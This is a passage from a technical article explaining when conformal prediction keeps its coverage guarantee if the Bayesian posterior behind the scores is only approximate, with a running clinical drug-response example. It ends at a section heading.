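# Conformal coverage when the underlying Bayesian inference is only approximate

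## Approximate posteriors and the conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a model's predictions into prediction sets, which are intervals of numbers or lists of labels that contain the true outcome at a rate the user fixes in advance, such as 90%. Bayesian inference uses data to compute how probable competing explanations are, and predicts from all of them at once. Statisticians have been combining the two for some time; Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, trace the idea to a 2001 paper. The conformal procedure takes the outputs of a Bayesian model, called the base model, and turns them into prediction sets. The Bayesian model brings in prior knowledge, which can keep the sets small, and the conformal procedure guarantees how often they contain the truth.

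Bayesian inference is rarely exact in practice. Software returns an approximation, and increasingly a neural network produces it in a single pass, as in Scientist AI, a proposed AI system that relies on approximate neural inference over theories. Whether the conformal guarantee still holds when the approximation is poor depends on where the procedure uses it.

### Theories, posteriors and their approximations

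Suppose a clinic is testing a drug and wants to predict whether the next patient will respond. It considers three theories, which are that the response rate is 20%, 50% or 80%. A theory here is one hypothesis about how the data arise, or in a statistical model, one setting of the parameters. Before treating anyone, the clinic gives each theory a probability of one third, and these probabilities are the prior. Four patients then take the drug; three respond and one does not. If the response rate is θ, the probability of that sequence of results is θ³(1 − θ), which is called the likelihood of the theory. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescales the products to sum to one. The result is the posterior, the probabilities of the theories given the data.

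| Theory (response rate) | Prior | Likelihood of the record | Exact posterior | A network's approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.333 | 0.0064 | 0.037 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.0625 | 0.365 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.333 | 0.1024 | 0.598 | 0.30 |
| Probability that the next patient responds | 0.50 | | 0.668 | 0.56 |

The bottom row holds the posterior predictive, the prediction for a new outcome averaged over theories by their posterior probability. (The last column, for later use, shows what an imperfect neural network might return for the same data.) In general notation, with data $D$, features $x$ of the new case and a candidate outcome $y$, the posterior predictive is

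$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int f_\theta(y \mid x)\, \pi(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta ,$$

where $f_\theta$ is the prediction of theory θ and $\pi(\theta \mid D)$ its posterior probability.

With three theories, the rescaling step is one addition and three divisions. A realistic model has many continuous parameters, so the sum becomes an integral over every possible setting. The integral has a formula for a few matched pairs of prior and likelihood, known as conjugate models. Deliu and Liseo (2025) point out in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* that outside these pairs, neither the posterior nor the posterior predictive has a closed form. A grid quickly becomes impractical as parameters are added, because ten values for each of twenty parameters make 10²⁰ theories.

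Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the classical way to avoid computing the integral. It moves through the space of theories so that, over a long enough run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. This produces a list of theories, typically several thousand, over which the user averages predictions. Fong and Holmes call such samples "asymptotically exact", meaning exact in the limit of an endless run. Variational inference searches a convenient family of distributions, often the Gaussians, for the member closest to the posterior. Both methods solve a new problem for each new data set. *From Mice to Trains* (2026) contrasts them with amortized inference, in which a neural network is trained once and can then be applied to any data set with negligible computation.

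*Posterior SBC* (2025) divides amortized inference into two stages. In training, a simulator repeatedly draws a theory from the prior and generates artificial data from it, and the network learns which theories go with which data. At inference, the network takes the real data and produces approximate posterior samples, usually in well under a second. According to *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026), the output depends on the network's design and can be only a single best estimate, the parameters of an approximate posterior, or a learned transformation that makes the posterior easier to sample.

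*Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) describes the training objective in amortized inference as the mismatch between the approximate and true posteriors on data sets generated from the prior and the simulator. A network can do well on this objective and still be far off on the user's own data set, especially if the simulator would rarely produce similar data. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026) adds that trained networks absorb incidental features of their training data, such as the number of observations, and generalize poorly to other designs.

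### Three errors that look alike

Suppose events that a model gives an 80% probability happen 65% of the time. Three different faults could cause this gap, and the gap alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

The model may be wrong, and exact computation would not fix that. If the drug's true response rate is 65%, none of the clinic's theories is correct. With thousands of patients, the exact posterior would concentrate on the 50% theory, because a record with 65% responses fits the 50% theory slightly better than the 80% theory. The clinic would become very sure of a wrong number, and it would need a better list of theories to correct the error.

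The model can also be fine while the approximation of its posterior is wrong. In the last column of the table, the data, prior and theories are the same, but the prediction is 0.56 where Bayes' rule gives 0.67. Sometimes the error comes from the network's output format. The network in *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) returns a mean and a variance, so every posterior it can express is a Gaussian. If the true posterior has two narrow peaks of equal weight, at −1 and +1, the Gaussian that training would favour is centred at 0, where the true posterior has almost no mass. Longer training will not move that centre, but a richer family of distributions might.

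Sampling noise is the most benign of the three. If the clinic knew the exact posterior only through 100 independent draws from it, its estimate of the 0.668 would typically be off by about 0.017; with 10,000 draws, by about 0.0017. Drawing 10,000 samples from the network's posterior, on the other hand, gives a very precise estimate of 0.56. (An MCMC run that stops too early can suffer from both faults at once, since its samples are few and also come from the wrong places.)

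### What the conformal guarantee covers

A conformal procedure needs a score that measures how badly a candidate outcome fits the base model's prediction. For a Bayesian base model, the score can be computed from the posterior predictive, for instance as one minus the predicted probability. If the clinic's network were worse than the one in the table and put all its probability on the 80% theory, a response would score 0.2 and a non-response 0.8.

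The procedure also needs a calibration set, which in the simplest version consists of labelled points not used to train the base model. Suppose the clinic has nine more patients, six of whom responded. With $n$ calibration points and a target of $1-\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest calibration score, where $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$. For nine patients and a target of 80%, $k = 8$, and the eighth smallest score is 0.8. The prediction set for the next patient contains every outcome whose score is at most the threshold, which here means both outcomes.

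The guarantee attached to such sets is

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha ,$$

where $X_{n+1}$ stands for the features of the new case, $Y_{n+1}$ for its true outcome and $C$ for the prediction set. This is coverage, or validity. The probability ranges over the calibration data and the new case together. It describes someone who repeats the whole exercise many times, each time with fresh calibration patients and a fresh patient to predict.

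A clinic has only one calibration set, and with that set, coverage on future patients may be above or below the target. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the exact distribution of this coverage when the data are independent draws from one source, no scores are tied, and the model stays fixed during calibration. With 99 calibration points and a target of 90%, coverage averages 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The guarantee also averages over kinds of patient, so the sets may fail too often for older patients and too rarely for younger ones.

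The conformal guarantee requires the data points, including the new one, to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. A mixture of exchangeable distributions is also exchangeable. This suits Bayesian models, because patients who are independent given an unknown response rate remain exchangeable after averaging over that rate. A response rate that drifts from month to month breaks exchangeability.

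The Bayesian counterpart of a conformal set is a credible set, a set of outcomes to which the posterior predictive assigns probability $1-\alpha$. Deliu and Liseo compare the probabilities attached to the two sets. The conformal probability is over repeated draws of the data and the new case from the real source, whatever it is. The credible probability holds the observed data fixed and treats the new outcome as a draw from the posterior predictive, so it is only as good as the posterior. The clinic's overconfident network would give "response" alone as an 80% credible set, although the exact posterior predictive probability of a response is 67%. The conformal set from the same network avoided that mistake, but it excluded no outcomes.

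If the prior and the likelihood are right and the computation is exact, credible sets cover at their stated rate, averaged over theories in proportion to the prior. Outside that case, *Uncertainty Quantification for Quantum Fidelity Estimation* (2026) notes, they generally have no finite-sample guarantee of coverage, and a wrong model can make coverage worse. In *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection*, Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on data from 442 diabetes patients, with a target of 80% and 50 random splits of the data. Under a reasonable prior, the credible intervals covered 78.5% of outcomes. Under a prior that strongly favored very little noise, they covered only 49.2% and were much narrower, so they would have looked more precise to a user despite being less reliable. The conformal version covered 80.0% with the same bad prior.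 (Its formal guarantee differs slightly from the one above, in that coverage reaches the target with a chosen probability over calibration sets.) The undercoverage in this experiment came from a wrong model; with 8,000 MCMC samples, the approximation was presumably good.

Wu and colleagues' second comparison is weaker evidence against the credible sets. On a breast cancer data set, these sets covered 98.9% against a target of 80%, which the paper treats as a fault. But with only two labels, non-empty sets from an accurate classifier can hardly cover much less. The conformal methods got down to about 80% by returning empty sets for some patients, and few doctors would find that more useful.

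### Where the posterior enters

Conformal prediction comes in several versions, and an approximate posterior does something different in each.

Split conformal prediction trains the base model on one part of the data and computes the threshold from another, as the clinic did. It requires only one fit, but training on less data tends to make the prediction sets wider.

Full conformal prediction takes each candidate outcome in turn, adds it to the data as if it had occurred, refits the model, and keeps the candidate if its score does not rank too high among all the scores. It uses every data point for both fitting and calibration, but it requires one refit per candidate.

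Weighted conformal prediction is used when the deployment distribution $Q$ differs from the calibration distribution $P$. It weights each calibration point by the ratio $dQ/dP$, which measures how common such a point is in deployment relative to calibration, and computes the threshold from the weighted scores.

In split conformal prediction, the statistician computes the posterior once from the training data and uses it to define a fixed score. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove coverage for any such score, even if the model behind it is "an extremely poor fit to the data", because coverage depends only on the rank of the new score among the calibration scores. The guarantee therefore holds even when all three errors described on the previous pages are present, though they may well make the prediction sets larger.

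Full conformal prediction requires a separate posterior for each candidate value, so a grid of 100 candidates would mean 100 MCMC runs for a single prediction. Practitioners therefore take shortcuts, such as reusing old posterior samples or adjusting the fitted parameters by one small step. *Approximating full conformal prediction* (Bhattacharyya, Zhang and Barber, 2026) observes that these shortcuts typically come without a general finite-sample guarantee. They treat the new point differently from the others, but the proof requires a symmetric score, one that does not depend on the order of the data points used for fitting. An inaccurate refit that treats all points alike would still meet this requirement.

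The third way approximation error can affect coverage is through the weights on calibration points, which correct for differences between the calibration and deployment populations. Suppose that 20% of the calibration patients are elderly but 50% of the patients in deployment will be. The correct weights are 2.5 for an elderly patient and 0.625 for a younger one. If a Bayesian model has to estimate the deployment share and its approximate posterior puts it at 30%, the weights become 1.5 and 0.875, and the threshold depends too much on the younger patients.

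### Two things called importance weighting

The literature in this area uses "importance weighting" for two operations, and it is easy to mistakenly apply a conclusion about one to the other.

Fong and Holmes avoid refitting by reweighting posterior samples, each of which is a theory. Each sample's weight is proportional to the candidate outcome's probability under that theory. In the clinic's example, adding a hypothetical non-response means multiplying each theory's posterior probability by its probability of a non-response and rescaling. The exact posterior of 0.037, 0.365 and 0.598 becomes 0.090, 0.550 and 0.360, which is what the clinic would get by starting over with five patients. The same step correctly updates the network's column to 0.18, 0.68 and 0.14, but the column was wrong to begin with. Using a finite list of samples also adds sampling noise.

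The other operation, used in weighted conformal prediction, weights the calibration points rather than the theories. These weights change how much each patient's score counts towards the threshold. If they are wrong, the threshold is calibrated for the wrong population, however good the posterior used to compute the scores.

Weights on theories are harder to judge, because their effect on coverage depends on where they are used. Fong and Holmes use them in the refit, where only the new point enters by reweighting, so poor weights could break the symmetry of the score. Wu and colleagues use the same formula in a split procedure. Their score for any point depends on that point and on samples from the training posterior. The calibration labels do not affect it, so poor weights can make the sets larger but not invalid.

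## Why split conformal coverage holds for any score

Split conformal coverage depends on how a new patient's score ranks among the calibration patients' scores. If the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration patients, every rank is equally likely. This remains true even with a bad posterior, which changes everybody's score, because the same posterior is used to score every patient.

### The rank argument

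Let $Z_i = (X_i, Y_i)$ be the $i$-th of $n$ calibration points, and let $Z_{n+1}$ be the new case, whose outcome is still unknown. The statistician trains the base model on other data and uses it to build a score $s(x, y)$, which takes features and a candidate outcome and returns a number. The function $s$ is fixed before the statistician uses the calibration labels.

The proof conditions on the training data so that $s$ is fixed, and it requires the other $n+1$ points to be exchangeable given those data. Independence from the training data is enough, but Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a weaker condition also works. If the training, calibration and test points together form one exchangeable sequence, the later points remain exchangeable given the earlier ones. The guarantee therefore holds for the particular network a clinic has trained, not just on average over networks it might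 have trained. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this training-conditional coverage.

If the new outcome were known, we could compute the scores $S_i = s(X_i, Y_i)$ for all $n+1$ points. Reordering the points only reorders the scores, so the scores are exchangeable too. This step works because the same function scores every calibration and test point, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) stresses.

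Suppose that no two scores are equal. Each of the $n+1$ scores is then equally likely to be the smallest, equally likely to be the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The new score takes each rank from 1 to $n+1$ with probability $1/(n+1)$, so for any $k$ up to $n$,

$$P\big(S_{n+1} \text{ is among the } k \text{ smallest of } S_1,\dots,S_{n+1}\big) = \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

In practice we can't sort this list, because the new score depends on the unknown outcome. But the new score is among the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$ scores exactly when fewer than $k$ calibration scores lie below it, that is, when it is no larger than the $k$-th smallest calibration score. That threshold, $\hat q$, depends only on known quantities.

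It remains to choose $k$. The smallest integer for which $k/(n+1)$ reaches $1-\alpha$ is $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$. The prediction set contains the true outcome exactly when $S_{n+1} \le \hat q$, so its coverage is $k/(n+1)$. Rounding up adds less than one to $k$, which gives

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \frac{k}{n+1} \;<\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives both bounds, but the upper one requires the scores to have a continuous distribution. The "+1" matters when there are few calibration points. With ten points and a target of 80%, the formula sets the threshold at the ninth smallest score, which covers 9/11 of new cases, or 82%. Without the "+1", the threshold would be the eighth smallest score, which covers only 8/11, or 73%.

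The proof does not depend on how close the posterior is to the exact one. Coverage holds even if the base model has the wrong likelihood, the network is barely trained, or the score formula has a bug. The only requirement on the score is that the same fixed function is applied to every calibration and test point.

Ties leave the lower bound intact but can raise coverage well above the target. The clinic's overconfident network can return only two scores, 0.2 for a response and 0.8 for a non-response. With nine calibration patients and a target of 80%, the threshold is 0.8 unless at least eight of the nine respond, and a threshold of 0.8 includes both outcomes. If the true response rate is 65%, coverage is about 96%. Angelopoulos and colleagues bound this excess by adding to the upper limit the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. Ties are almost certain for this clinic,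 so that bound is uninformative. The clinic could break ties by adding small random noise to each score. This would lower coverage to exactly 80% but would sometimes exclude an outcome by chance.

### A posterior centred in the wrong place

Suppose the outcome follows N(0, 1) but the approximate posterior predictive is N(2, 0.5²). Its mean is too high by two standard deviations of the outcome, and its standard deviation is half the true value. Its central 90% credible interval, from 1.18 to 2.82, contains only 12% of outcomes.

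Split conformal prediction with the score $|y-2|$ measures how far actual outcomes fall from the model's centre. With a large calibration set, the threshold approaches 3.28, the distance within which 90% of outcomes fall.

| Interval | Range | Width | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% credible interval from the approximate predictive | [1.18, 2.82] | 1.64 | 12% |
| Split conformal interval, scoring by distance from 2 | [−1.28, 5.28] | 6.56 | 90% |
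| Shortest possible 90% interval | [−1.64, 1.64] | 3.29 | 90% |

The conformal interval has the right coverage but is twice as wide as necessary. Nearly all the outcomes it misses are below −1.28, and more than a third of its length covers values above 3, which almost never occur.

The whole excess comes from the wrong centre. The overconfident spread costs nothing here, because the score measures distance from 2 and never uses the 0.5. Scoring by the predictive density would not change this, since for a Gaussian the density falls steadily with distance from the centre and so ranks outcomes in the same order. A predictive of N(0, 0.5²), equally overconfident but centred correctly, would lead to the shortest possible interval. (If the model's stated spread varied from patient to patient, errors in it could matter, because a density score would then compare patients on the wrong scales.)

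A different score can remove the bias. An exercise in Angelopoulos and colleagues' book calibrates the two ends of the interval separately, using signed errors and half of α on each side. In this example, the lower end moves to −1.64 and the upper end to 1.64, so even the badly biased model yields the best interval. This works because the bias is the same for every case. If the network were 2 too high for some patients and 2 too low for others, and the features did not distinguish the two groups, no pair of cut-offs would correct the errors.

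### Scores that come from a sampler

Most approximate posteriors reach the user as samples, and a fresh run gives different samples. The score is then random even when the patient and the outcome are fixed. A typical one is

$$s(x,y) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_{\theta_k}(y \mid x),$$

where $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$ are theories drawn from the approximate posterior. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note in passing that such a score is random and that conformal theory extends to it. The extension depends on how the software handles its random seeds, the numbers that determine which samples come out.

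Suppose first that the clinic draws $K$ samples once, stores them, and uses them for every calibration patient and every new one. Given these samples, $s is again a fixed function$, so the rank argument applies. Coverage therefore holds for every possible set of stored samples, including unrepresentative ones.

The clinic may instead run the sampler afresh for each patient. The data point for patient $i$ is then the pair $(Z_i, U_i)$, where $U_i$ is the seed of that patient's run. If the seeds are i.i.d. and independent of the data, the pairs are exchangeable. The same fixed function maps each pair to its score, so the scores are exchangeable too and the proof still holds. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) proves the same for a score that averages over several noisy copies of each input, with fresh noise for each point.

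One shared run and separate runs for each patient both reach the target coverage, but they distribute the errors differently. For example, an extreme sampler might return a predictive centre of 0 or 2 with equal probability when the truth is N(0, 1). The score is the outcome's distance from that centre. With one shared run, coverage is 90% whichever centre the sampler returns. With a separate run for each patient, the threshold settles at 2.86, so coverage is 99.6% for patients whose run returned 0 and 80% for patients whose run returned 2, an average of 90%.

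Mixing the two schemes can also work. Sornwanee (2026), in *Full Conformal Prediction under Stochastic Non-Conformity Measure*, proves coverage for full conformal prediction, which includes split as a special case, when all scores share some of the randomness and the rest is independent from score to score. Given the shared part, each score must follow the same random rule. For example, a network could use one random initialization for all scores and a newly shuffled training order for each.

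The coverage guarantee can fail when the calibration patients share one run and the new patient gets another. Sornwanee gives a minimal example with two calibration points, where every score is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the data. The two calibration points share one number, and the new point gets a separate one. At a target of two thirds, the threshold is the shared number, and the new score falls below it half the time. Adding more calibration points that share the same number would leave coverage at 50%, even for a target of 99%.

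In this example, the scores individually have the same distribution, which the literature has sometimes treated as sufficient. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) state in a footnote to *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that a randomized algorithm need only treat the data points symmetrically "in a distributional sense". Sornwanee finds similar statements in three other papers and refutes them with a counterexample in which the procedure errs half the time, whereas a valid one would err at most a third of the time. The scores must be jointly exchangeable, so it also matters which of them share a seed.

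A clinic could make this mistake without noticing. It might calibrate with one stored set of posterior samples and lose them when the server restarts, after which the software draws new ones. With the sampler that returns a centre of 0 or 2, the possibilities are as follows.

| Centre during calibration | Threshold | Coverage if the new run returns 0 | Coverage if the new run returns 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
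| 0 | 1.64 | 90% | 36% |
| 2 | 3.28 | 99.9% | 90% |

All four combinations are equally likely, and coverage averages 79%. A real sampler with thousands of draws would vary far less between runs, so the loss would usually be small. The clinic can avoid this loss by storing the samples or by using a fresh seed for every patient from the start. It must also accept the first run for each new patient, because if a doctor reruns the sampler until the set looks small enough, the new patient's seed no longer comes from the same distribution as the others.

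Reweighting posterior samples inside the score, as in Wu and colleagues' split procedure, changes nothing in this argument. With stored, equally weighted samples, the reweighted predictive probability of $y$ is

$$\frac{\sum_k f_{\theta_k}(y \mid x)^2}{\sum_k f_{\theta_k}(y \mid x)} ,$$

which depends on $x$, $y$ and the stored samples and on nothing else. Applied to the clinic's approximate posterior of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, the same operation gives a response a probability of 0.62 and a non-response 0.51. (The two need not add to one, since each comes from a different hypothetical update.) One minus these values gives scores of 0.38 and 0.49, and every patient with the same outcome gets the same score, whether that patient belongs to the calibration set or comes later.

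### Reusing the calibration data

The proof fails at its first step if the calibration labels have influenced the score function $s$. The function then fits the calibration patients better than it fits the new one, and the new patient's score tends to rank too high.

Calibrating on the training points can greatly reduce coverage. For example, when least squares fits 50 coefficients to 100 points with standard normal features and noise, the errors on those points have a standard deviation of about 0.71, compared with about 1.42 on new points. Nominal 90% intervals calibrated on the same 100 points then cover about 59% of new outcomes. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this shortcut "deletion", since it leaves the new point out of the fit while keeping the others in, and they warn that it often leads to severe undercoverage. A network that memorized the calibration labels would do worse still,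 because all its calibration errors would be zero, and so would the threshold.

Amortized inference allows this mistake during both training and inference. A network trained only on simulated data is safe at first because it has never used the real calibration labels, but it stops being safe if it is fine-tuned on them. The mistake is less obvious at inference. If the data set given to the network includes the calibration patients, their outcomes shape the posterior and hence the score, even though the network's parameters have not changed. The clinic therefore has to divide its real patients between the network's input and the calibration set before it queries the network.

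Using the calibration data to choose between models is a milder form of reuse. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a user with two pretrained models who keeps whichever has the lower squared error on the calibration set, and then calibrates on that same set. The guarantee no longer applies because the choice of model depended on the calibration labels, even though the training did not.

How much coverage this costs depends on the number of candidates and on the size of the calibration set. Consider a deliberately bad case, in which 20 equally good networks have unrelated scores on the same patients and the user keeps the one with the smallest threshold. The winner is then the network whose threshold came out lowest by luck. With 99 calibration points and a target of 90%, its expected coverage is about 84%; with 1,000 points, it is about 88%. Real candidates tend to find the same patients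 difficult, so their scores move together and the loss is smaller. A user who wants the exact guarantee can select on one part of the held-out data and calibrate on another. (The same care applies to CANVI, a method that chooses among several amortized posteriors.)

### Changing the sampler after calibration

The second step of the proof requires scoring calibration points and new points with the same function. This step fails if the base model changes in any way after calibration, such as through a new version of the network, more sampling steps or a different numerical setting.

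The table of centres above also applies to this situation. If a clinic calibrates with the accurate model and then deploys the biased one, its intervals cover 36% of outcomes. If the model instead improves after calibration and the clinic keeps the old threshold, the intervals cover 99.9% of outcomes but are about twice as wide as they need to be.

Improving the posterior can lower coverage if the threshold stays the same. Many scores divide the error by the model's predictive standard deviation, so that uncertain cases get wider intervals. Suppose a sampler stopped early gives a predictive distribution of N(0, 1.5²) when the truth is N(0, 1). The calibration errors are small relative to the overstated spread, so the threshold for a 90% target is only 1.10 predictive standard deviations. The clinic then runs the sampler for longer and gets the exact answer, N(0, 1). The old threshold now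 produces the interval from −1.10 to 1.10, which covers 73% of outcomes, down from 90%.

Rescoring the calibration patients with the new sampler and recomputing the threshold fixes this. For an amortized network, rescoring takes one forward pass per patient. No new labels are needed as long as the old ones were not used in the update.

The coverage guarantee still holds when computing time varies between patients, as long as the same rule sets it for everyone. A sampler may run longer on difficult patients, for example until its estimate stops changing, because that rule is part of the score function. The guarantee no longer applies if the clinic calibrates with ten seconds per patient and then allows a minute for each new patient.

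### New cases that differ from the calibration cases

The remaining assumption is that the data themselves are exchangeable. This can fail because the population changes, which weighted conformal prediction tries to correct, or because of how people use the system. If the calibration patients are a random sample from the clinic but doctors request predictions only for cases that puzzle them, the new cases are harder than the calibration cases even though the clinic's population has not changed.

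The score does not protect against such shifts, because the threshold comes entirely from the old patients and nothing in the procedure checks whether a new patient resembles them. Jessica's blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* lists misreadings found in medical papers, including the belief that the score does protect against shifts. Some papers describe the score as a measure of how strange a new patient is, as though the procedure would detect an unfamiliar case and widen its set.

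A poor posterior can make a distribution shift more harmful. If the true distribution in the Gaussian example moves from N(0, 1) to N(−1, 1) after calibration, the accurate model's interval covers 74% of outcomes, while the biased model's interval covers 61% despite being much wider. If the true distribution moved to N(1, 1) instead, the biased model's interval would cover 99%. Coverage is therefore guaranteed regardless of the model's accuracy only while exchangeability holds.

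Barber and colleagues bound the possible loss. Let $S$ be the list of all $n+1$ scores, and let $S^{i}$ be the list one gets after swapping the new case with the $i$-th calibration case. Then

$$(1-\alpha) - P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(S, S^{i}\big),$$

where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Under exchangeability a swap changes nothing, and the bound is zero. If the cases are independent and the new score's distribution lies within 0.02 of the calibration scores' distribution, coverage falls short by less than four percentage points. The bound concerns only the scores, so a shift in features that the base model ignores may do no damage. It is also hard to use as a check in advance, because the user rarely knows the distance.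 On Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues found that ordinary conformal intervals stayed far below their 90% target over a substantial stretch of time.

### How much a finite calibration set can promise

Even when every assumption holds, the number of calibration points limits the guarantee in two ways.

The threshold is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ scores, and no such score exists if $k$ exceeds $n$, which happens whenever α is below $1/(n+1)$. With nine calibration patients, the clinic can get a finite threshold for at most 90% coverage, since 95% would require the tenth smallest of nine scores. By convention, the threshold is then set to infinity, so the set contains every possible outcome and is valid but useless. A finite threshold requires at least 999 calibration points for an error rate of one in a thousand, and 999,999 for one in a million. A better posterior does not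 lower these numbers, because the procedure's only evidence about error rates is the calibration scores.

Second, 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets, and the clinic has only one. If the points are independent draws from one source and the scores have a continuous distribution function $F$, then coverage on future patients, given the calibration set, is $F(\hat q)$. Applying $F$ to the scores turns them into independent uniform draws on [0, 1], so $F(\hat q)$ is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ such draws and has a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. This distribution doesn't depend on the score or the posterior, so the chance of getting a threshold with coverage below 90% is the same for a good network as for a bad one.

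For $n = 1000$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the standard deviation is about 0.0095, so coverage lies between 88% and 92% in roughly 95% of calibration sets. The clinic would need about four times as many calibration points to halve this spread. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a simpler bound, $e^{-2n\Delta^2}$, on the probability that coverage falls below the target by $\Delta$ or more. The bound is very loose here. For a shortfall of two percentage points or more, it gives 45%, whereas the Beta distribution gives about 2%.

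A clinic that wants a stronger guarantee than average coverage can use a slightly higher threshold. If it uses the 916th smallest of 1,000 scores instead of the 901st, at least 95% of calibration sets will give coverage of 90% or better. In the biased Gaussian example, this widens the interval only from about 6.56 to 6.75. However, the argument requires independent draws. If the data are only exchangeable, coverage given one calibration set need not concentrate near the target, no matter how large the set is.

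Because all future patients share one threshold, their errors are not independent. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) extends the rank argument to a series of new cases, each ranked among all the scores before it. With nine calibration patients and a target of 80%, the set covers the next patient with probability 8/10. If it does, it covers the patient after that with probability 9/11. The probability of covering both is therefore 65.5%, compared with 64% if the errors were independent.

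A clinic can use the same calculation to interpret an audit. If it calibrates on 1,000 patients at a target of 90% and then checks the prediction sets on 100 new patients, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, mostly because the audit is small. Observed coverage of 85% would be unremarkable, but 75% would be strong evidence that the clinic has reused its calibration data, changed its sampler or begun to see different patients.

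## Full conformal prediction needs symmetry, not accuracy

Full conformal prediction uses every patient's data to compute both the posterior and the threshold. But the fitting procedure has to treat the new patient exactly as it treats the others, and not every method of approximating the posterior does.

### The algorithm and its proof

Suppose the clinic has $n$ past patients, $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$, and a new one with features $X_{n+1}$. For each candidate outcome $y$, it takes four steps:

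1. Add $(X_{n+1}, y)$ to the records, as if $y$ had occurred. Call the result the augmented data set, $D^y$.
2. Compute the posterior from $D^y$.
3. Score all $n+1$ patients against that posterior, which gives $S_i^y = s(Z_i; D^y)$, with $(X_{n+1}, y)$ as the last patient.
4. Keep $y$ if $S_{n+1}^y$ is no larger than the $k$-th smallest of the $n+1$ scores, where $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$.

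With the clinic's first four patients (three responses, one non-response) and a target of 60%, $k$ is 3. If the candidate is a non-response, the exact posterior after five patients puts the probability of a response at 0.58. The three responders then score 0.42 and the two non-responders 0.58. The third smallest score is 0.42, and the candidate's score is higher, so the clinic rejects it. If the candidate is a response, the new patient shares the lowest score and the clinic keeps the candidate, so the prediction set contains only "response". At a target of 80%, $k$ is 4, and the set contains both outcomes.

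The proof requires a symmetric score, which means that for every reordering $\pi$ of the data,

$$s\big(z; (z_{\pi(1)},\dots,z_{\pi(n+1)})\big) = s\big(z; (z_1,\dots,z_{n+1})\big).$$

Coverage depends on only one candidate, the true outcome. When $y = Y_{n+1}$, the augmented data set consists of $n+1$ real patients, who are exchangeable by assumption. Barber and colleagues call a patient "strange" if their score exceeds the $k$-th smallest. At most $n+1-k \le \alpha(n+1)$ patients can be strange.

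Symmetry enters at the next step. If two patients trade places in the records, the posterior stays the same, and so does each patient's score. The scores are therefore exchangeable, and every patient is equally likely to be strange. The set misses the true outcome exactly when the new patient is strange, so

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \notin C(X_{n+1})\big) = \frac{1}{n+1}\, E\big[\text{number of strange patients}\big] \le \alpha .$$

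Unlike in split conformal prediction, the score function depends on the outcomes of all $n+1$ patients, and the model may overfit them badly. This doesn't harm coverage, because the model overfits the new patient as much as the others.

### Why the exact posterior is symmetric

For a model in which outcomes are independent given the theory, the posterior on the augmented data is

$$\pi(\theta \mid D^y) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\, f_\theta(y \mid X_{n+1}) \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_\theta(Y_i \mid X_i).$$

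The order of the factors in a product makes no difference. As Fong and Holmes note, the posterior predictive computed from $D^y$ is therefore a valid score. The argument never uses the truth of $f_\theta$ or the quality of the prior. Deliu and Liseo accordingly state the guarantee for any working model, any prior and any sample size. (Their printed procedure evaluates past outcomes at the new patient's features, apparently by a slip. Symmetry requires each patient's own features.)

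Accuracy is not necessary for the proof, and it is not sufficient either, because even an exact posterior can depend on the order of the data. If the clinic's model lets the response rate drift from month to month, each patient's factor depends on their place in the sequence, so reordering the records changes the exact posterior.

### Approximations that keep symmetry

Variational inference that starts from a fixed point and treats all $n+1$ patients alike is symmetric, even if the Gaussian it returns is far from the true posterior. A neural network that takes its data as an unordered collection is also symmetric. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that such symmetries alone do not make a network's answers converge to the right ones. Conformal coverage does not require this convergence.

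A sampler's output is random, but symmetry in distribution is enough if a single run supplies the posterior samples for all $n+1$ scores. If the clinic restarts the sampler for each candidate from a starting point that does not depend on the data, reordering the patients does not change the distribution of the posterior samples, so the scores are jointly exchangeable. Sornwanee's counterexample does not apply because all the scores share one run.

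The sampler does not need to run for long. Ten steps from a fixed start may produce a useless posterior, but they treat all patients alike. *Optimizing In-Context Learning for Efficient Full Conformal Prediction* (Deng, Park and colleagues, 2025) counts standard stochastic gradient training as symmetric for the same reason. Such training is symmetric if the software shuffles the records before each run, but not if it always processes them in the order the clinic stored them.

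### Approximations that lose it

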